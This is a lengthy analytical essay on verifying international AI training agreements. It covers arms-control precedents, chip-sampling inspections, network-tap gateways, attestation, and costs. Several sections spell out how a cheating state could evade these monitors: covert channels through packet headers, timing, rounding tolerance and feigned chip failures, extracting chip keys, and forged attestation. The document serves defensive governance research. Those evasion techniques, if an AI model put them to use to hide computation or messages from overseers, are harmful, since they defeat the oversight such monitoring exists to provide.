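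The covers also had to be checked, because anything that hides a secret from an inspector can also hide a violation. A US Department of Defense text gives the dimensions of the cover for Russia's SS-25 missile, including the cover's assembled length of 229 centimeters. It also records the US understanding that Russia would add further measurements, visual checks and seals to confirm that the cover was placed on the inspected missile in the agreed way. A datacenter operator who boxes in part of a server will likewise face the argument that the box could hide a violation.

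START protected the design of the weapons much more than their whereabouts. Its inspections of suspected secret assembly sites covered only facilities on an agreed list, according to a summary from the Federation of American Scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) describes the database that the parties kept under START's successor, New START, which listed the weapons' locations, numbers and technical characteristics. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that New START was the first of the two treaties to let inspectors verify the actual number of warheads on a missile rather than just a maximum. The two nuclear powers came to accept more intrusive counting over time, but they had already decided to disclose where the weapons were. An AI agreement might have to work without disclosure of locations.

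Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member may demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, even a site whose owner has disclosed nothing. The host may then manage the inspectors' access. The convention's verification annex lets the host remove sensitive papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. The host can also restrict chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, and ask inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of touring them all. If it withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

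Random selection and yes-or-no analysis would carry over to datacenters fairly well, but the timetable would not. A host may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the perimeter. Traces of nerve agent can survive that long, but an operator can erase a training run from a cluster's memory in minutes. Managed access would therefore be useful only if something had recorded the chips' work beforehand. The challenge procedure is also largely untested, since no member used it in the convention's first 25 years.

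An attempt to agree on inspections for biological weapons failed in July 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention after more than six years of talks. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not improve verification of compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, he was saying that it fell short of the minimum and exceeded the maximum. Many governments, including American allies in Europe, had been willing to finish the draft and thought that imperfect inspections would still deter some cheating. Biology is an uncomfortable precedent for AI because the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, staff can clean it quickly, and the companies that own it guard their methods closely.

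The most direct attempt to ease the tradeoff is the information barrier, a device that makes a sensitive measurement and shows only whether the item passed. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency specialists worked on one for checking plutonium from dismantled warheads. Detectors inside a closed system would measure the radiation from a sealed container. A simple computer would compare the result with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and turn on a green or a red light. The inspector would never see the radiation spectrum, which reveals details of the warhead's design.

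No treaty has used that system, but a cruder version of the idea helped produce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it could not accept them on its own soil. In the second round of talks, it asked for intrusive access to only one production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Both sides signed the treaty knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

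These cases are encouraging, but a good technique doesn't guarantee an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must be open to a deal before it matters how they would enforce one. New START expired in early 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits in place, but Washington wanted a better agreement that would include China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that by late September the two countries had no nuclear arms control treaty in effect and had not begun talks on a replacement.

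### Taking the chips to the inspector

Shavit proposes that the Prover ship the sampled chips to a neutral site, so that inspectors don't have to enter the datacenter. The chips are generally in servers that are easy to remove from the rack. Before shipping, the Prover removes sensitive parts such as the storage drives. The working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the weights are not shipped with the chips.

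At the neutral site, the inspector checks the chip's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for tampering. The firmware has to store the hashes in permanent memory on the chip, because the drives stay behind. Shavit also offers a version in which each chip signs its hashes and sends them to a central server as it works. On-chip storage suits a secret facility better because the facility can stay cut off from outside networks.

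The number of shipments depends on the size of the run the Verifier wants to catch. Shavit calculates that, for an owner of 100,000 chips, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within 30 days of its end. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would require about 770. A company could manage either number without much disruption.

START allowed something similar. The host could drive a mobile launcher to a special site for the warhead count, or sail a submarine there on the surface. But inspectors were entitled to watch the launcher or submarine for the whole journey, so they had to be present at the start. In Shavit's method, the Prover has the chip to itself between the request and the delivery, so the Verifier depends on tamper-evident packaging and on any attack leaving physical damage that the attacker could not conceal.

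Moving chips to the inspector keeps the site's layout, guards and customers secret. It doesn't hide the site's size, because the Verifier must know how many chips the Prover owns to draw a fair sample. A defense ministry could in principle declare a cluster without disclosing its location, since the inspector needs a serial number and a delivered chip, not an address. This would not be possible if the regime also required location verification.

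### Recording what crosses the cable

A shipped chip carries only occasional samples of its past work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and colleagues, proposes a continuous record made at the edge of the datacenter. Their Secure Gateway Device is a network tap that copies or fingerprints the traffic on every link between the cluster and the outside world. It is meant to stop anyone from running undeclared work in the cluster and sending the results out over those links unnoticed.

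Traffic from the internet usually reaches a datacenter encrypted, and a gateway near the entrance decrypts it. The device would go between that gateway and the network that distributes requests to the chips, where it can read the traffic unencrypted. If the operator also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the Prover has to keep the keys for later. A large site would probably need many devices, each covering a group of chips.

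Each packet has a header with addressing information and a payload with the content. The device hashes the payloads in groups and sends only the hashes to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the original data. As with training transcripts, the Verifier can later challenge any hash, and a trusted cluster repeats the work behind it. The number of challenges needed does not grow with the amount of traffic. If the Prover has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96% chance of exposing it.

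Headers need different treatment because a sender can choose some of their fields freely, such as the port number when opening a connection. Someone who used port 5000 to mean zero and port 5001 to mean one could send a secret bit with each connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at a thousand connections a second. The device overwrites all such fields with random values and keeps a table for translating the replies. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can encode a message in the gaps between them.

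Whoever chose the random values could hide messages in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side's number generator commits to a value, both then reveal their values, and the device combines the two. As long as one side chooses honestly, the other cannot control the result.

Each side also has to be sure that the other isn't using its equipment to cheat. The Verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes, and the Prover will worry that it might leak business secrets along with them. The hashes therefore leave on a dedicated optical fiber with a passive splitter, a piece of glass that sends part of the light down a second path and has no software to hack. The splitter gives the Prover a copy of everything sent on the fiber. Because the Prover has the same traffic that the processor hashes, it can compute the hashes itself and compare. Optical isolators, which let light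 through in only one direction, stop the Prover from interfering with the Verifier's copy.

A malicious processor could still leak information by sending correct hashes and encoding a message in the delays between them. To prevent this, the Prover adds its own unit, which releases the hashes at regular intervals. This unit could alter the hashes, so a second splitter behind it lets the Verifier check that they come out unchanged.

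No processor in the device needs the trust of both sides. Each processor can belong to a party the other side suspects, because the suspicious side can see everything the processor sends. This avoids the problem that defeated decades of work on information barriers, which required both sides to trust the same electronics. The two sides still need to trust how light behaves in glass, but either can test that with its own equipment.

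Because language models' answers are predictable, hashes that cover too little text can reveal them. The models write in tokens drawn from a vocabulary of around 200,000, so if each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the Verifier could hash every possible token in advance and read all the answers from a lookup table. The paper calculates that a single specialized chip could work out a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month. Sending at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over a hundred packets, would prevent this.

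Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. They give no price for equipping a full datacenter. Most of the components already exist, and stock exchanges use similar taps to keep exact records of trades. However, the team has not shown that the device would be fast enough. Their simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, and by their figures a cluster of 100,000 chips would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. They argue that reprogrammable chips and existing commercial network software could keep up, but agree that somebody still has to build and test the device.

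### What the gateway leaves unsolved

The Prover has to store everything the device hashes for as long as the agreement requires. For 100,000 chips running constantly, the paper estimates a year of outgoing traffic at 1,260 petabytes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte drive, storing it would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the datacenter's cost. This estimate is deliberately high because it assumes 200 bytes of formatting per token and no compression. The archive's contents may be a bigger problem than its price. It would hold customers' prompts and the models' responses, including material that a company might otherwise have promised to delete. Intelligence services would want to steal it, and an honest company that lost part of it would appear to have cheated.

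The gateway only supplies evidence for replaying the work, and the replay itself is a separate problem. A replay needs the same tolerance for rounding errors as a repeated training segment, and a Prover can hide data inside that tolerance. The paper estimates the hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits per second in the worst case, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The remedy is software that makes every calculation exactly repeatable. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released such software for one of its large models, reportedly with little loss of speed, so this gap may close fairly soon.

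Smaller leaks will remain. An operator could pretend that a chip had failed partway through an answer and encode a message in the point where the answer stopped. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this would leak about one kilobit a day at normal failure rates. Leaking a model that way would take far too long to be practical, but a kilobit is 125 letters, enough to describe a useful algorithmic detail. The gateway is therefore much better at preventing a secretly trained model from leaving the building than at containing what the researchers learned from training it. It also doesn't prevent the training run itself. The same team is working on taps for the traffic between chips to address that.

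The gateway is useful only if all data leaving the building passes through it. The largest gap is that the paper leaves others to ensure this. A second cable would defeat the gateway, and a radio transmitter or signals sent over the power line might too. Somebody has to search the site for these and keep watching it, which brings back the intrusion the gateway was meant to avoid.

Arms inspectors have guarded exits before. Under the 1987 missile treaty and then START, Americans stationed outside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk checked what came out of the gate without touring the production lines. They could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. A drive holding a frontier model's weights fits in a coat pocket, so guards at a datacenter would have to search everyone who left. A commercial operator might accept this, since some already screen their staff at the door. The owner of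 a secret military cluster would first have to reveal its location to a rival.

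## What verification would cost developers and inspectors

Compliance overhead is the cost of verification as a share of what a developer spends on compute. Shavit thinks developers would comply with a 1% overhead much more readily than with a 20% one, even if governments could force them to pay either. A developer that spends $1 billion a year on compute would pay $10 million at 1% and $200 million at 20%. If the overhead comes from slower chips, a 100-day training run would take one extra day at 1% and 20 extra days at 20%, and in a close race the 20-day delay may matter more than the money.

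He also draws on arms control to argue that the strictest possible checks may be of limited use because they can make parties less likely to comply. He would favor the checks that detect the most for the least money, and he wants researchers to find cheap, less exact tests that trigger expensive ones only when something looks wrong. If a cheap test uses 0.5% of a run's compute and sends one run in fifty to a complete re-run, checking uses an average of 2.5% of a run's compute, compared with 100% for re-running everything.

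The total has several parts, and they fall on different parties.

| Cost | Who pays | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses to save weight snapshots | Developer | Chips per run, if one paused chip holds up the others |
| Storage of training transcripts | Developer | Number and size of runs |
| Re-running segments | Whoever supplies the trusted cluster | Total compute, if the share re-run stays fixed |
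| New or retrofitted hardware | Chipmakers for the design, chip owners for each unit | Number of chips |
| Inspectors | Verifier | The world's chip stock, divided by the smallest run that matters |
| Delay | Developer during a run, everyone while the hardware is unfinished | Slowdown per step, years of engineering |

Shavit expects the overhead from pauses, storage and re-running to grow roughly in proportion to the developer's total compute, so it would stay at about the same percentage as the industry expands, but the cost of inspectors scales differently.

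### Pauses, storage and re-running

In Shavit's design, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, so a run on 100,000 chips would have about 10,000 pauses a day. The chips work in sync, so one chip's pause could hold up the whole run. If that happened every time, each second a snapshot takes would stop training for about 12% of the day.

How long each pause lasts depends on how the snapshot is copied. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a full H100 holds about 5 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the snapshot is 10 gigabytes. The link to the host computer carries about 64 gigabytes per second in one direction, so the copy takes 0.16 seconds and the run loses 1.8% of its time. Over an encrypted link of 10 gigabytes per second, the copy would take one second. The firmware could instead copy the snapshot within the chip's own memory, which moves about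 3 terabytes per second, and send it out later. This would cut the loss to below 0.1%, but the chip would need enough spare memory. These figures are calculated estimates, because nobody has tried the scheme on a large run.

Storage is cheap by comparison. A saved copy of a 405-billion-weight model, with the extra numbers needed to resume training, takes up about 5 terabytes. A thousand copies would fit on about 175 drives of 28 terabytes each, costing about €90,000 before backups. The developer needs such records for its experiments as well as its final runs, but even many times this much storage would be small compared with the archive of network traffic that the gateway design requires.

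Re-running segments could be expensive, but saving the model's weights more often reduces the expense. If a forger has altered 5% of a run's steps, checking 45 randomly chosen segments gives a 90% chance of hitting at least one altered segment, however many segments there are. If the record has 1,000 segments, re-running 45 takes 4.5% of the original compute. If the developer saves weights ten times as often, the segments are shorter and re-running 45 takes only 0.45%, while the extra drives cost less than €1 million. A trusted cluster of about 740 chips could then keep pace with a run on 165,000. Smaller forgeries require more checks. A 90% chance of catching a change to 0.5% of the steps takes about 460 segments, or 4.6% of the compute even with the more frequent saves.

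Published measurements come from models far smaller than frontier ones. *SciCheck* (2026) tests whether a submitted training run is genuine, using networks of about 300,000 weights on a single H100. Re-running ten segments took 1.5% as long as retraining for one type of network and 13% for another. The complete procedure took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as retraining because the checker first had to train a reference model. Peak storage fell by a factor of 5 to 17 when the developer committed to the saved weights one pass through the data at a time and could discard most of them early. A frontier model has over a million times as many weights, so these figures are at best a hint of what verification would require at that scale.

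*OVIG* (2026) reduces verification overhead by accepting a training run unless it fails a committee's spot checks, and it requires a deposit that the developer loses if caught cheating. Saving states less often and auditing a smaller share of the run both lower the overhead further. In the paper's comparison, a method that records decisions along the model's entire computation, so that a replay matches exactly, had 4.75 times the verification overhead and needed over 1,100 times as much storage and transmitted evidence. But the audited share can't fall indefinitely, because a developer that faces a check one time in a hundred must stand to lose about a hundred times what it would gain by cheating. Companies can post such a deposit for ordinary commercial work, but it is hard to imagine one large enough to deter a government that wants a military advantage.

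Zero-knowledge proofs would do away with the shared cluster, but they are still far too slow for any of these budgets.

### How many chips inspectors must check

The Verifier has to examine enough chips to find at least one that took part in a forbidden run and saved a snapshot of it. Shavit gives the required number as

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H* / *aTC*)(1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × (*T*ₘ / *T*)

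where

- *s* is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- *p* is the desired probability of catching the run
- *H* is the size of the run in FLOP
- *a* is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day
- *T* is the length of the run in days
- *C* is the total number of chips from which the Verifier samples
- *f* is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day
- *T*ₘ is the length of a monitoring period in days, and so the longest the Verifier is willing to wait after the run ends.

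A run of *H* FLOP finished in *T* days needs at least *H*/*aT* chips, which is a share *q* = *H*/*aTC* of the stock. The chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot in *T*ₘ days is 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ). Multiplying this by *q* gives the chance that a single random inspection succeeds. Subtracting that product from one and raising the result to the power *s* gives the chance that *s* inspections all fail, which the Verifier wants to be no more than 1 − *p*. The last factor in the formula, *T*ₘ/*T*, accounts for the fact that a run spanning several periods goes through several rounds of inspection.

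A cheater therefore gains little by using fewer chips for longer. If a run uses a tenth of the chips for ten times as long, those chips face ten times as many rounds. Shavit finds that stretching a run a hundredfold lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection more likely.

His standard case sets *p* at 90%, both *T* and *T*ₘ at 30 days, and *f* at 0.1. The natural logarithm of 0.1 is −2.30, and 1 − e⁻³ is 0.95. When *q* is small, log(1 − 0.95*q*) is very nearly −0.95*q*, so

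*s* ≈ 2.30 / 0.95*q* ≈ 2.4 / *q*

Catching a run that uses one chip in a thousand therefore takes about 2,400 inspections a month. Raising the chance of catching it to 99% would double that number. Saving snapshots ten times less often, to shorten the pauses, would leave evidence on only 26% of the chips and multiply the inspections by 3.7. Saving them more often would reduce inspections by at most 5%, so one snapshot every ten days is close to the best compromise.

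For his worldwide example, Shavit assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of just under 10²⁵ FLOP. Each chip can do about 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, so the run needs about 1,270 chips for 30 days, or 0.0127% of the stock. Dividing 2.42 by that share gives about 19,000 inspections a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the work requires 232 inspectors. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use ten times as many chips, so 23,000 inspections a year would be enough.

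Only the stock's total computing power matters here, so 10 million of Shavit's faster chips are equivalent to 30 million H100s. The actual stock is getting close to that level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it above 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, and Epoch's later estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, these equivalents compare chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers. Shavit uses 16-bit speed, which is about half as high on an H100, so each equivalent counts as 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in his formula.

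| Chips sampled, in H100-equivalents | Inspections a year for 10²⁵ FLOP | Inspections a year for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million (Shavit's example) | 232,000 | 23,000 |
| 20 million (end of 2025) | 153,000 | 15,000 |
| 60 million (if the stock triples in a year) | 459,000 | 46,000 |
| 1.7 million (OpenAI, end of 2025) | 13,000 | 1,300 |

The last row uses the estimate of OpenAI's computing power in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. A regulator that trusted the company not to pool chips with others could monitor it for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP with one or two inspectors. Monitoring a single company isn't enough between rival states, because a government could order several firms to contribute a few chips each. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the whole world's stock of chips, which is why the larger figures matter.

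These numbers could be too high or too low, depending on the assumptions. Shavit assumes the cheater's chips run at peak speed. If they reach only 15% to 35% of it, as Denain and Wu assume for real training runs, the cheater needs more chips, and today's 153,000 inspections fall to between 23,000 and 54,000. But snapshots from the first *H* FLOP of a run don't prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. The formula therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. To catch a run totaling 10²⁵ FLOP, a Verifier has to halve *H* and double the inspections. Training with 8-bit numbers would double them again, because the same chips would finish in half the time.

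The trend matters more than any of these corrections. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, so the number of inspections needed to catch a run of fixed size tripled too. Better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of at least three a year on the estimates that Barnett cites. Keeping that capability out of reach would then take nine times as many inspections each year as the year before, which no inspectorate could sustain for long. The trend is favorable for the largest runs, because their compute has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the stock did in 2025. Catching another Grok 4 would take about 3,000 inspections a year at the present stock. Random inspection is therefore practical for policing frontier runs, but within a few years it becomes impractical for policing runs of the same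 capability.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that enforcement costs rise as the compute threshold falls because more actors become able to break the rules.

### Why spot checks of records stay cheap

Checking records is easier because the number of checks needed doesn't grow with the total number of records, just as a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. If a fraction *x* of a developer's records is false, *k* random checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵏ. For *x* = 0.1% and *k* = 3,200, the chance of missing every false record is 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4%, which gives the 96% chance of detection that *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* reports for the gateway's records.

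As the total grows, 0.1% of it represents more computation. If every record stands for the same amount of computation, 0.1% of a year's work by 100,000 H100s at peak speed is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the thresholds under discussion. For the world's whole stock of chips, it is 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the Grok 4 training run used. The Verifier therefore has to repeat the 3,200 checks for each cluster instead of doing them once for the world. One round a year for 200 clusters of 100,000 chips would take 640,000 checks. Software can do most of them, so the burden is far lighter than 640,000 visits would be.

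Honest errors can also look like cheating. If one genuine record in a thousand fails to reproduce, an honest developer can expect about three failures in 3,200 checks, the same number as a cheat who falsifies 0.1% of records. Engineers on both sides must spend time investigating those failures, so spot checks take little work only if software makes calculations exactly repeatable.

### Comparison with the nuclear inspectorate

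Shavit notes that his 232 inspectors would be slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. But they would carry out 232,000 inspections, each of a single chip, preferably on a bench at a central location. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 sites.

The assumption that an inspector can check 1,000 chips a year depends heavily on that bench. According to NEI Magazine, nuclear inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at sites in 2023. With about 280 inspectors, that is about 50 days each. An AI inspector who spent 50 days in the field would have to check 20 chips a day, while one at a central site could spread the work over the year and check about four a day. Even four may be too many if the inspector has to rule out tampering by a foreign intelligence service. If properly examining each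 chip took a week, the same program would need over 4,600 people. A sensible Verifier would probably read the hashes on all the sampled chips and take only a few apart.

The IAEA's safeguards work costs roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget, or just over half a million euros per inspector, including laboratories, equipment and analysts. At that rate, 232 AI inspectors would cost about €125 million a year. This is about €12 per chip if spread over 10 million chips, and less than 6% of the price of one datacenter with 100,000 chips, based on the cost implied by the gateway paper's storage estimate. Governments that could agree on a treaty would be unlikely to abandon it over this cost.

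Chip owners would also lose some computing time. If each inspection took away an eight-chip server for a week, Shavit's 232,000 inspections would idle about 0.36% of the chip stock at any time. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would require 23,000 inspections and idle a tenth as many chips.

### New hardware and retrofits

Secure hardware is the least certain cost. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe a small auditable processor that monitors an AI chip's work, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering or responds to it by disabling the chip. They roughly guess that developers would tolerate a burden of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if leaders firmly supported it.

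The design encrypts data leaving each enclosure so that nobody can read or alter it on the way. Encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. On an H100, whose links to neighboring chips carry 900 gigabytes per second, encrypting that traffic would take an estimated 3% of the chip's computing power. Encrypting everything that moves in and out of the chip's main memory would take about 11%.

Tests on real machines show a larger slowdown. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the effect of confidential computing, a set of chip features that keep a workload encrypted and let outsiders check which software is running. They trained models with and without these features on one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. For a model with 41 billion weights, the features lengthened a training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, a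 slowdown of 13%. A model of similar size that uses only some of its weights at a time slowed by 11%, and training with 8-bit numbers slowed by 24%. The arithmetic ran as fast as before, and the whole slowdown came from encrypting the data that chips send each other. Petrie and Aarne's operation count doesn't capture this slowdown because it leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data. Running already trained models was only 1% to 3% slower with well-configured software.

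The two work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, but their figures are unfavorable to the technology. A slowdown of 10% to 13% would stretch a 100-day run to 110 to 113 days, and is already about twice what Petrie and Aarne think developers would accept under regulation. The tests covered a single server, while a frontier run needs thousands. With the features switched on, a network card can no longer read a chip's memory directly. The data has to pass through the host computer's processor and an encrypted channel that handles about 10 gigabytes per second, a tenth of what the fastest network cards can carry. A coming standard for secure connections between devices may remove this detour, but hardware for it has not shipped for these machines. Nobody has published a measurement of the slowdown across a full training cluster, let alone one that includes snapshots, logging and network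 taps.

Measuring compute on the chip might cost much less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews a design that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. Other designs use a separate processor to check everything entering and leaving the chip, but Ansari finds that published research has not addressed how much this would slow the chip. The cheapest option would be to reuse counters that Nvidia's chips already have, but engineers built those for debugging, and Ansari rates them the weakest against a determined cheat.

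Chips already in datacenters need a retrofit, and any price for one is still a guess. If a chip costs $30,000, a budget of 1% of its price would allow $300 for the extra processor, the enclosure and the installation. Equipping 20 million such chips would then cost $6 billion, or $30 billion at 5%. Baker and colleagues think that network taps and sensors could go onto existing chips, but the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip, and some insecure chips might have to be replaced. Petrie and Aarne suggest swapping the network card for a secure version, which would be possible but costly for large cloud companies that have built their own cards.

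Repairs would add to the cost. Meta's records from training Llama 3 imply about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or 48 a day in a cluster of 100,000 chips. Not every failure requires a technician to open the server, but when one does and the enclosure has to stay shut, the operator must either replace the whole unit or have spare chips already installed.

A less ambitious retrofit would use seals and cameras, as nuclear inspectors do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends research on using them to detect tampering with chips already installed. This is likely to be the cheapest option because many datacenters already have cameras, but someone would have to check the seals in person.

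Time may be a tighter constraint than money. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones at the frontier. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big datacenter projects of this decade. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip metering as being at the research stage, with no working prototype. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about retrofits and think one version could be designed and tested in under two years.

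If the stock of chips triples every year, today's chips will be a ninth of the total in two years. But they will still be equivalent to 20 million H100s, and just as usable for a hidden training run.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for the hardware until it exists. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips in datacenters and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The equipment is ordinary and the salaries are modest, so this is probably the cheapest form of verification available, but it requires letting foreign inspectors into the buildings.

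## Withstanding cheating by governments

A government that lets inspectors into its datacenters may still try to deceive them. Shavit ranks resistance to such cheating highest among the requirements. It is also the hardest to meet, because the government being inspected owns the chips, employs the guards and makes the laws that bind the staff.

### What a cheating state controls

Shavit assumes that the Prover is what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it can still appear compliant. This makes the Verifier's task easier, because it needs only a high enough chance of detecting cheating and doesn't have to make cheating impossible. But cooperation with inspectors is weak evidence of compliance, since a covert adversary will admit them, answer their questions and hand over records just as an honest state would.

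Most computer security relies on at least one of the parties involved being honest. A bank that distrusts its cloud provider, for example, can trust the chipmaker instead. Baker and colleagues point out that under a treaty, one government may coordinate the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user against the Verifier. Many of the security experts they interviewed said that this differs from the threats they normally study. As of early 2025, most of the specific problems that Baker and colleagues listed were receiving little or no research. However, a treaty can give the Verifier the right to make site visits, which the bank lacks.

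Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was following an agreement. They expect that if a treaty banned large training runs, a violator would train in secret and spread the work widely. Inspectors might then have to monitor fairly small datacenters as well as large ones. They add that the two countries might not need to check each other for a while if export controls and strong security kept frontier development inside the United States, where domestic law would be enough.

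A state can also cheat through its companies and blame the violation on a rogue firm. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations on their own territory or hardware. They are closer to the evidence than an international inspector, so a failure to report would suggest they were involved.

### Attestation and confidential computing

Attestation is a way for an outsider to learn which software a chip is running without taking the owner's word for it. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that is supposed never to leave it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts up, a small program in its permanent memory runs first and loads the next piece of software, which loads the next, up to the operating system. Before each piece *s* runs, the chip hashes it and mixes the result into a running record *M*:

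*M*′ = H(*M* ‖ H(*s*))

H is the hash function, ‖ means placing one value after the other, and *M*′ is the updated record. Software that loads later can add to the record but can't remove what is already in it.

The Verifier then sends the chip a random number. The chip replies with a signed report that contains this number, the final record and the version of its firmware. The number shows that the report is not a copy of an old one. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the record with the value that the approved software should produce. A related feature, secure boot, prevents the chip from starting any system software that lacks an approved signature.

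Confidential computing combines attestation with encryption. The chip uses a key that no software can read to encrypt what it writes to memory, so the machine's operator sees only scrambled data. Suppose a Verifier wants to test a secret model with secret questions. Both sides first read the program that will run the test. The developer encrypts the weights, the Verifier encrypts the questions, and each releases its decryption key only after the chip has attested that it is running that program. The chip then signs the result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

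One proposal would extend the idea to everything a chip does. For each job, the chip would sign a certificate recording the code, the data and the resulting model. It would also keep a count of its certificates in secure storage, so that the Verifier would notice if one went missing. This would give inspectors a more exact account than any outside sensor could, but nobody has yet shown how system software could reliably recognize weights and training data that an owner had disguised.

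Companies already have a commercial reason to develop trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas of a chip where programs can run. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use them to assure users that the company can't read their AI requests (Gloria Z, 2026, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*). The user's device checks the chip's attestation before it sends anything. A treaty inspector could make much the same check, so governments might be able to build on a system that companies set up for profit.

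Attestation leaves gaps even when the chip reports its measurements accurately. It covers only what the chip measures. The security firm Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's design, stressed that settings outside the measurement can change how a program behaves. Attestation also identifies the software without showing that it follows the rules. To check this, someone must read the source code, which developers may refuse to show, and confirm that it produces exactly the program the chip measured.

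A valid report also covers only one protected workload, not anything else the chip may be doing. Gloria Z calculates that leaving 1% of capacity unaccounted for in a datacenter with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would allow 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden computation in about 100 days. A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets its strict limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. With 100,000 such chips, 1% would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time.

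### When the suspect owns the chip

Engineers designed these features mainly to stop attackers who reach a machine through its software, such as a system administrator at the cloud company. They relied on locked cages and security cameras to stop anyone with physical access. Under a treaty, the government suspected of cheating owns those cages and cameras. Gloria Z thinks a government could fairly easily extract the keys from a chip in its possession. Attestation from that chip is then worthless, because the government can use a key to sign a report about software that never ran.

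The manufacturer is another weak point. A chip's signature is trusted only because a company such as AMD, Intel or Nvidia has certified its key, and anyone who can issue such certificates can make false reports look genuine. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable to depend entirely on manufacturers based in one country. Requiring signatures from several parties would reduce reliance on any one of them. Another possibility is to derive each chip's key from tiny physical irregularities in its silicon, so that the manufacturer never has to generate one.

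Security hardware has a poor record of resisting attack. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 flaws that researchers discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had passed a demanding certification. One specialist told Baker and colleagues that the security community had broken every dedicated security chip it had obtained. Phones offer a better precedent. Bypassing an iPhone's secure boot was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't had an update for years.

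Unlike many software flaws, flaws in a chip's silicon usually can't be fixed with an update, so they last for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing computing power equal to the 20 million H100s sold by the end of 2025 would cost $600 billion. No treaty could require that each time someone found a serious flaw, so the parties would have to keep using chips they knew were insecure.

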